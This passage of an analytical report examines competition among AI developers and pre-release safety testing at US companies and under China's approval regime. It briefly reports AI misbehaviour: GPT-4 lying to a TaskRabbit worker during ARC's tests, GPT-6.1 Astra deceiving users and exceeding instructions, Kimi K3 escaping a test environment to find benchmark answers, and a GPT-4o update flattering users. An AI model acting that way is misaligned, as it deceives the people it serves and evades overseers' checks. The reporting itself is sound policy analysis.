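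Players with similar averages can behave very differently. People varied widely, while most models repeated much the same pattern. When the researchers sorted the human players into four groups, the most cautious group contained 39% of the people, but 99% of GPT-5-nano's runs would have fallen into it. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it was almost no help in predicting what GPT-5-nano did. Claude Opus 5 was nearly always unsafe at the lowest maximum risk and almost never at the highest, which is how Fernández Domingos and Han had expected people to respond to risk.

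Instructions had a much larger effect than the state of the race. Changing the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised the rate of unsafe moves by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitude to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe moves was 16%, 27% and 22% respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano's was 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of companies, although Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests it would. But this isn't a fair test of that model, because adding companies also changed the points for each move. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33%) than when leading (20%).

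A model can choose a move without understanding the game. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The newer models may understand the game much better, though the study doesn't show it. A researcher who used language models in place of people could find that developers are careful or reckless, depending on which model played.

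### Players and companies

People who play an anonymous 20-minute game for £2 are a poor substitute for a company with safety staff, lawyers and shareholders. The usual reply is that a simple game isolates an incentive that companies also face. Researchers can therefore use the experiment to suggest how competition might work, but not to measure how strongly a real developer responds.

Experts do expect real developers to respond to competition. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. Competitive dynamics ranked among the five most severe. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years if developers and governments took no additional measures. The survey measured expert opinion,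 not what developers have done, and its definition of the risk already stated that racing makes unsafe releases more likely.

Unlike the players, companies also have reputations to protect. But the launches of Bard and Ernie Bot showed that a company's share price can fall because it is late or cautious on stage, as well as because it is careless. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, considered reputational losses a weak sanction, but he was writing about breaches of ethics guidelines, and a faulty product probably harms a company more.

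Liability could be a stronger incentive. Arbel and Tokson (2026), two American law professors, argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that if governments did not treat AI as a race, developers would take the time to test their systems, "if only to avoid liability". The experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Its setback works like a severe penalty for carelessness, yet players took as many risks at the 90% maximum as at 60%. A company can pay people to calculate such odds and should respond to them better than the players did, but it may still give less weight to a penalty that comes late. The lawsuit over GPT-4o, for instance, came the year after the launch, when any advantage from launching early was gone.

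### Whether "race" is the right word

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls the race between the United States and China "the most dangerous fiction". He considers it largely an American story and thinks the real race is among US companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a paper he co-wrote, describes technology firms promoting the story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Their motive is obvious, since the threat of losing to China is an argument against regulating them.

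In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) partly agree, writing that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but that the United States could provoke it into doing so. Two of them had similarly denied in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a race to artificial general intelligence was under way.

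Arbel and Tokson object to calling competition in AI a race, because it has no finish line and a breakthrough often helps rivals catch up. OpenAI's o1 showed in September 2024 that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in chip-making machines and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, but attribute this to factories and practical know-how that are much harder to copy. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that the most popular model in Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month in 2025.

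Statements by Chinese political and business leaders show ambition in AI, but they don't establish that China is racing to reach superintelligence first. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called on the country to "secure a competitive edge in AI", though *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* (Wong, 2025) notes that he did not name the United States. Alibaba's chief executive has said that artificial general intelligence is now the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg headline cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025).

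There may also be a single prize, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, if AI systems can do AI research. On the view that Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, the first developer to automate this research could improve its systems so fast that nobody would catch up. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader down. The two sides differ mainly on this point, and the launches of 2023 and 2024 cannot settle it.

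A race can also begin because people believe they are already in one. Arbel and Tokson point out that each government sees the other's investment as a threat and increases its own, and the increase then looks like proof that the race already existed.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's description fits the timing of chatbot launches in 2023 and 2024 well. According to insiders, OpenAI timed ChatGPT and GPT-4o with American rivals in mind, while Chinese firms mainly responded to each other. A launch timed to beat a rival's can reasonably be called a race, but the word is misleading for the two years of competition as a whole, which nobody won.

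If most of the competitive pressure on a developer comes from companies in its own country, a testing rule that applies to all of them would slow them equally, and none would lose its place. If most of it comes from abroad, the same rule could put them all behind their foreign competitors, and only an agreement between governments would remove the pressure.

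## Testing before release at US developers

Outsiders learn how companies test their models from company publications, former employees who speak on the record, and insiders who talk to reporters anonymously. Companies want to look careful, people who resigned in a dispute want to look right, and readers can't judge an anonymous source's motives. The most convincing evidence comes from several admissions that embarrass the people or companies making them.

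### Six months for GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after training it. By its own account, it spent six of those months on safety research, risk assessment and improving the model. Outside experts searched for dangerous uses, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests. The company said GPT-4 complied with requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, an outside non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested whether the model could copy itself to new servers and acquire money without human help. ARC connected it to a program that let it run code and hand tasks to copies of itself. In one exercise, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC still found the model ineffective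 at both copying itself and acquiring money. But ARC could not train it further for these tasks and did not have access to the version that OpenAI released, which accepted longer inputs and was better at solving problems.

OpenAI said it took those six months partly because of "acceleration risk", the danger that a race could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring forward more powerful AI. To find out how much GPT-4 would add to this risk, OpenAI asked forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions how the launch date, publicity and sales method would affect specific signs of acceleration. They predicted that OpenAI could reduce acceleration by waiting another six months and by publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

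OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 without the delay the forecasters had advised, and published a long list of exam results with it. It wrote that recent releases, presumably meaning ChatGPT, had shown that keeping publicity quiet achieves little when people can easily try a new ability themselves. That is a reasonable objection to the forecasters' advice on publicity, but not to their advice on timing. On timing, OpenAI said only that the launch balanced limiting risk against allowing useful applications and learning from them, and that its forecasting methods were experimental.

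All of this is OpenAI's account of its own conduct, but the part about the forecasters is credible because the company had little to gain by publishing advice it had not followed. OpenAI was willing to spend six months on safety work while it believed it was ahead, but not a full year. Following the advice to wait another six months would have moved the launch to September 2023, after Google released PaLM 2 and Anthropic released a version of Claude with a 100,000-token context window.

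Anthropic had held back a model even earlier. The company wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Holding the model back probably did not slow the competition. According to Reuters' anonymous sources, rumours of the unreleased chatbot helped persuade OpenAI to release its own sooner.

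### The letter asking for a pause

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release. The letter called for a six-month pause in "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" and gained more than 50,000 signatures in under two months.

Few of the early signatories expected a pause. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of them, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Most wanted to draw the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and leaves out everyone who refused to sign, but it is good evidence that not all of the 50,000 signatories thought a pause was realistic.

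No major US developer announced a pause in response to the letter. Elon Musk signed it, and his company, xAI, released Grok-1 in November. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely partly because companies did not trust each other to stop. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought that the letter had given companies an excuse to be cautious and that they had slowed down, but conceded that nobody could know. Both men were observing from outside the companies. The letter asked developers to stop training new models but did not ask them to test finished ones for longer, so a company could have complied and still rushed out a finished model.

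### Google and Microsoft in early 2023

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the launch of the new Bing in February 2023 that "a race starts today" and that the company would move fast. Google set up a fast-track review for AI products, according to a report by Kevin Roose that Struckman and Kupiec cite.

Nadella spoke on the record, but he was promoting a product and did not say how Microsoft tested it. Google's fast track is better evidence of a changed process, and it fits the accounts of lawyers reviewing a feature in a day and of employees calling Bard's announcement "rushed". But faster reviewers do not necessarily skip anything, and Google gave Bard to selected testers for several weeks before opening it to the public. There is strong evidence that Google hurried its reviews, but much less that it dropped particular safety tests.

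### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, is the best-documented example of hurried testing. OpenAI chose the launch date with Google's conference in mind, according to insiders, and invited staff to the launch party before testing began. The Washington Post described the tests in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted.

This was OpenAI's first major chance to use its new procedure for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Testers completed the evaluations in a single week, despite complaints from employees. Three people told the newspaper anonymously that members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet the launch date. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

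OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A representative of the testing team, who also spoke anonymously, said one week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team had afterwards agreed not to work this way again. Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

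The representative also said that in April he had agreed a fallback plan with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. He said the team also rehearsed for a few weeks, booked human evaluators in several cities and warned the company's safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results. These preparations were more careful than the anonymous critics' account suggests, but the plan allowed OpenAI to keep the launch date by switching models. A more cautious company would have been ready to delay the launch.

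OpenAI and its critics agree that the company set the release date first and that the testers completed the tests in one week, but they disagree about whether that was good enough. The representative's admission is the strongest evidence of haste, because he was defending the company and had reason to deny it.

Former employees who spoke under their own names support the general account but add little about GPT-4o. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", but he had led a different safety team. William Saunders described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates, but he had left in February, three months before GPT-4o came out.

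OpenAI's six months of testing for GPT-4 included all its safety work on the model, whereas the one week for GPT-4o covered only the tests for catastrophic risks, so comparing the two periods exaggerates the change. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also held back GPT-4o's voice feature until the autumn for further safety tests. No one has shown that the hurried tests missed a catastrophic danger, and the employees who complained had expected the model to pass. The later lawsuit over a teenager's suicide concerns a harm these tests did not cover.

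### What the companies had promised

The week of testing embarrassed OpenAI partly because it had made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety testing in the summer of 2023. More than a dozen companies made these commitments, including Anthropic, Google and Meta. The commitments covered independent testing and public transparency, and the White House said they would last until similar regulation came into force. Andrew Strait, a former ethics researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Post that the public had "no meaningful assurances" that companies were following their internal policies.

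Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also wrote frameworks in 2023 and 2024 in which a developer names dangerous abilities, tests its models for them, and lists the safeguards it needs before going further. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023 and quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. According to The Decoder, OpenAI divides dangerous abilities into two levels. It must have safeguards in place before releasing a model with "High" capability, and during development of one with "Critical" capability. An internal group recommends what to do, but OpenAI's management decides.

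*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. New laws increasingly build on these frameworks, for example in reporting requirements, so a company that rewrites its framework may change what it has to report.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not fully followed its own rules in their first year. It had completed one set of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The missing techniques matter more than the delay, because a model that seems harmless in a weak test may do more for a determined user. Anthropic judged the risk minimal. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments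 from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

### If a rival releases first

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards at "a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

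Some experts praised the new framework's clearer risk categories, Fortune (2025) reported, while Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. The clause about rivals is fairly narrow as written, since another company has to act first and OpenAI has to announce its own change, but OpenAI decides whether these conditions are met.

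Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. One executive told TIME, in an interview that Semafor quoted, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company stopped while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

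Anthropic's policy now contains two promises to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

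Neither promise applies when a close rival has weak safeguards, the situation in which competition would put the most pressure on Anthropic. The promises resemble the result of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a developer can take precautions only if it has a large enough lead. Anthropic's argument is serious, because stopping alone might do little except change who is in front. But any developer could make the same argument, and if each regards the others as less careful, none has to stop. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to judge its competitors.

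Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of this policy as current on 2 December. The company can still pause when the policy does not require it, as it explained in April after readers found the wording unclear. Because it is no longer committed to pausing in most situations, outsiders can criticise it for failing to pause in those situations but cannot say that it broke its own rule.

### Whether longer and larger models needed different tests

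A longer context window can make earlier safety results out of date. Security experts who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2023 found that it could explain weaknesses in a program if the code was short enough to fit into its window. OpenAI named the limited window as one reason GPT-4 was of little use for hacking. Extending a model's window to 128,000 or a million tokens removes part of that protection, even if nothing else about the model changes. Very long inputs also created a new way to weaken a model's safeguards.

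By 2026, how long a model could keep working had become a bigger concern than how much it could read. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks and first given to a limited number of the company's own staff. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. OpenAI thereby admitted that its pre-release tests had been inadequate for this kind of model. The case also supports its practice of starting with a small group of users, since the tests alone would not have found the problem.

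A model's size matters for testing mainly as a sign of how much training went into it. In October 2024 Anthropic decided to repeat its full assessment whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computation, so a model trained with three times the computation and methods three times as efficient has nine times the effective compute. This is a better trigger than the number of parameters, because a mixture-of-experts model can be very large without taking much compute to train. Testers could therefore learn little about what to look for from an announcement that a model had a trillion parameters.

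### Shorter tests in 2025, delays in 2026

Evidence of haste continued to appear for about a year after GPT-4o. From mid-2025 on, OpenAI and Anthropic announced several delays. The table lists the main cases.

| Date | Developer | What happened | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | OpenAI | launched its Deep Research tool before publishing the safety report | publication dates |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | reportedly cut the time and resources for safety testing | anonymous sources |
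| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | launched GPT-4.1 before publishing a safety report | publication dates |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | released a GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts | company admission |
| Jul 2025 | OpenAI | delayed its open-weight model | statement by a named executive |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI | disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training | company statement |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI | shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | statement by a named executive |
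| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | delayed its next model by six weeks | company statement |

The cases from February to April 2025 come from Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by former chief technologists at US regulatory agencies. The claim about reduced testing comes from the Financial Times, whose sources said that testers had less than a week for one major model. It resembles the account of GPT-4o a year earlier, which makes it more believable, but it rests on anonymous sources. Anyone can confirm that the safety reports were late by comparing their dates with the launch dates. A late report means that outsiders could not read the results before using the product, not that OpenAI had skipped the tests.

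The clearest failure is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025, which made the model so eager to please that it praised users for stopping their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update four days later. The company admitted that expert testers had said the model "felt slightly off", and that it had released the update anyway because the users who tried it liked it. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery, but OpenAI had no specific test for it before release. The episode shows that OpenAI put too much weight on users' approval. It is weaker evidence that rivals influenced the release, since OpenAI did not mention any, though a company competing for users has an obvious reason to value their approval.

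OpenAI's reasons for delaying its open-weight model in July 2025 are unclear. OpenAI vice-president Aidan Clark called the model's capabilities "phenomenal" but said the company needed more time to meet its high standards for open models. Samaa TV noted that Moonshot launched its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 on the same day. OpenAI may have wanted to make sure the model was safe, since a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. It may also have wanted to avoid an unfavorable comparison with Kimi K2.

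In 2026 the US government also began to influence release dates. In June it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The staggered launch is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done without the request.

That summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described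 this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages from early September, after extra safety tests. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level, and the company gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

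On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that advantage against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

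OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is the strongest evidence that a leading developer will still hold one back in a close competition. OpenAI abandoned its planned launch month, whereas in May 2024 it had kept the launch date and shortened the tests. A named executive gave specific, unflattering reasons. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, so the company probably did not shelve the model just for publicity.

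There are also less flattering explanations, which don't exclude a concern for safety. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, so OpenAI still had a new model to sell. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product, and customers would have complained. OpenAI confirmed the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over misuse of its models.

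Two months later Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier and was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates. The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's share price is weak evidence against the idea that investors always punish a developer for delaying a release.

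The delays of 2026 contradict the simplest version of the argument about races, in which a developer with close rivals cannot wait. Early in the year the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without regulation, Semafor reported, but by December both Anthropic and OpenAI had done so for a few weeks. The delays do not show that competition had stopped mattering, however. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had become much more dangerous, so the same willingness to take risks would have led to longer tests. A delay is also easier to justify when tests have found deception or a strong ability to hack than when they have found nothing, as with GPT-4o.

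Anthropic and OpenAI both want rules that would slow their rivals too. Anthropic has urged the US government to provide for pauses in AI training. OpenAI proposed in late November that developers agree on limits and prove that their safeguards work before exceeding them, according to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, and said that its own pauses had hurt it competitively. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, because shared limits would protect its position while it tests. Its proposal left open where the first limit should be and how developers could show that they had met the standard.

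## Approval and testing before release in China

In mainland China, a company that wanted to open a chatbot to the public had to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Government officials tested models before release, mainly to check the content of their answers. In the US, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when a model was ready, and developers had made only voluntary promises about testing.

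### Who had to file

The CAC and several ministries issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company that builds a model only for its own use is exempt.

An April draft of the rules would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before serving the public. According to the Library of Congress (2023), Article 17 of the final version limits this duty to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". Bit Wise, a pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor who interviewed Chinese lawyers, reported in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that this category covers almost any public chatbot or image generator.

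Article 17 also requires these providers to file details of their algorithms under an older rule for recommendation software, which allowed companies to file up to ten working days after launch. For public chatbots, the CAC added a second, much tougher procedure that the Measures do not describe. A company submits its own safety assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, and gives officials accounts to test the model before launch. If the officials are not satisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again. No company formally fails, but some may repeat this process for a long time.

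Scholars disagreed about whether the procedure amounted to licensing. Angela Zhang cited lawyers who said that many companies only had to register, while Matt Sheehan thought that regulators were withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan. A regulator that can test a product and keep it offline is in effect licensing it. However, the lawyers Zhang cited also said that the procedure kept changing and differed between companies.

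There is no reliable figure for the average wait, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that officials had conducted the audit in a conference room at its office. The company failed the first time for unclear reasons, asked its peers for advice and passed on the second attempt, but "the whole process took months", according to the article as quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*.

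### Baidu's 24 weeks

Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, 168 days later. Until then only invited users could try it. The waiting list grew to about 1.2 million before Baidu stopped disclosing the number, according to The National's *Baidu's ChatGPT-like Ernie bot leads public release of generative AI apps* (2023). Google opened a waiting list for Bard about six weeks after announcing it and dropped the list about three months after the announcement.

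The filing procedure can explain only the last part of Baidu's wait, since the Measures had been in force for just 16 days when the company was cleared. For most of the spring and summer, regulators were still writing the rules. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, also admitted in March that Ernie Bot was unfinished, so Baidu might have kept it in testing for a while anyway. But Baidu, like several rivals, opened its chatbot as soon as it had permission. The delay had deprived it of user feedback as well as customers. Li said the day the chatbot opened that feedback from a mass audience would help Baidu improve the model much faster.

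*AI-powered LLMs now open to public* (Fan, 2023) lists eight organisations in the first group to be approved: Baidu, ByteDance, Baichuan, SenseTime, Zhipu, MiniMax, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai AI Laboratory. iFlytek said that it had also been approved. Alibaba, which had introduced its chatbot in April, was still waiting for approval. The Star's *Baidu, SenseTime among first firms to win China AI approval* (2023) described the decision as freeing Chinese companies to compete openly with OpenAI and Microsoft, although the American companies' chatbots were not officially available to users in China.

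A second group of models followed in November. The third, in January 2024, had 14 models, including 01.AI's, according to 林's *Another 14 AI Large Models in Third Batch Registered With Regulator* (2024). The regulator's later totals are in Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

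| Date | Services filed with the CAC |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| July 2025 | more than 490 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 |

Jiang, in *More than 600 million on mainland now use LLMs*, put the pace in 2024 at more than one approval a day over six months. The CAC's totals imply about one every two days, because 64 of the 188 services had already filed by the end of 2023. The pace later increased, and the CAC added 133 services in September and October 2026, or more than two a day. Another 224 apps that call a model already on file only had to register with a local office.

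### Thirty-one risks and a pass mark

On 29 February 2024, TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which describes in detail what companies should test. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba, SenseTime, iFlytek, Zhipu and Baichuan, so developers helped write the test that their own models had to pass. Such involvement is common with technical standards, but it makes an impossibly hard test unlikely.

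The standard lists 31 risks in five categories and recommends a minimum number of test questions for each risk. The last column is the number of risks multiplied by that minimum.

| Category | Examples | Risks | Questions per risk | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 9 | 50 | 450 |
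| Commercial violations | copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violating other people's rights | defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Unreliability in sensitive services | wrong or useless answers in medicine or counselling | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the recommended size for the whole collection is 2,000, with monthly updates. The developer, or a firm it hires, draws at least 1,000 of the questions and checks the answers by hand, with keywords and with a classification model (software trained to recognise forbidden content). Under each method, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

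The standard's allowance of one bad answer in ten is less lenient than it seems, because it applies to the model's raw output, before any filter, and the company must also screen what users type. The bigger weakness is that all the risks count toward one average. If the collection has 2,000 questions and only the minimum 400 on socialist values, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 200 of them. A model could fail half of these and still pass if it answered everything else acceptably.

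A separate refusal test means that, at least on paper, a developer can't pass by having its chatbot refuse everything political. The tester draws 300 questions from a set of at least 500 that the model should refuse, and the model must decline at least 95% of them. The tester also draws 300 from a set of at least 500 that the model should answer, and the model may decline at most 5%, or 15 questions. The second set covers China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs" as well as gender, age and health. The Financial Times mentioned only the 5% limit, which makes the standard sound more open than it is.

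The standard applies to training data too. Developers may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". They must also check at least 4,000 pieces of the training data by hand, and 96% of those must be clean. Engineers told the Financial Times that this was harder because models learn mostly from English data (Davies, 2024, *Communist AI?*).

### Political content and dangerous abilities

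In May 2024 ChinaTalk asked SenseChat V5, a chatbot from a company that had helped draft the standard, for basic facts about the Cultural Revolution. It replied that it did not know and asked for a different question. It gave the same reply when asked who China's president was or what year Xi Jinping was born, though it answered the equivalent questions about Joe Biden. After each refusal the site closed the conversation and left it out of the user's history.

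SenseChat began to answer a question about relations between the United States and China, but stopped partway through a list and told the user to change the topic, so SenseTime was filtering answers as well as questions. Moonshot's Kimi often gave basic information from an online encyclopedia on historical questions that made SenseChat end the chat. ChinaTalk suggested that SenseTime was less able to steer its model by training and had to rely on filters. This was a few days' informal use, but it shows how bluntly an approved product could work, since a model should presumably answer a question about who China's president is.

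The standard has much lighter requirements on dangerous abilities. Under one sentence, providers should pay attention to long-term risks, be careful with AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and focus on the danger of people using AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The standard provides no test questions or pass mark for these risks. US developers' frameworks named similar dangers and described tests for them, although the companies could change those frameworks themselves.

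The standard recommends at least 400 questions on socialist values and none specifically on hacking or weapons. Three of the eight risks in the socialist-values category are plainly political (subversion, harm to the state's security or image, and separatism), but another is the promotion of terrorism, which American companies also try to block. A developer could include a question about making a weapon under "other content prohibited by laws", but it could also pass without finding out whether its model could help build one.

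A national standard replaced this document on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) keeps the 31 risks and the 90% pass mark. It adds regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Its requirements and list of risks no longer include the sentence about self-copying AI, malware and weapons. The translators at Georgetown University questioned how far regulators could enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies were competing fiercely and updating their models quickly.

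### What the developers published and promised

Chinese developers' reports from these years mostly addressed the same risks as the regulator. DeepSeek's January 2024 paper on its first large model described a safety test of 2,400 questions, written by a team of 20, in categories such as discrimination, trade secrets and other people's legal rights. These categories closely resemble those in the standard, which TC260 had circulated as a draft the previous October. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in December 2024 for a far more capable model, gives many benchmark scores and a detailed account of the training, but no results for dangerous abilities.

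In May 2024 Zhipu was the only developer from mainland China among the first 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to publish a framework defining what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Zhipu was not among the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025.

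In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry association. They agreed to test models for severe threats before release, protect data and be more open about safety. The commitments are evidence that Chinese developers recognised the same dangers as American ones, but they set no thresholds that outsiders could check, so they are weak evidence of what the companies did about those dangers.

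In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter asking for a pause, gave Zhipu and DeepSeek an F for safety. Its best grade was a C+, for Anthropic. The institute's index gives a lot of credit for published policies, and regulated companies have less reason to publish their own, so the grades may understate what the Chinese companies did in private. Tests of the models themselves avoid this problem. NIST reported that when the British and US government institutes tested Kimi K3 in 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or carry out attacks. In August, K3 also broke out of a restricted test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

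### Whether approval slowed releases

In 2023, the need for approval delayed the release of chatbots in China, at least those aimed at the public. Baidu, Alibaba and others had products that they could demonstrate but not open to general use. The delay was probably a few months for Baidu, which would have needed some of that time for testing anyway.

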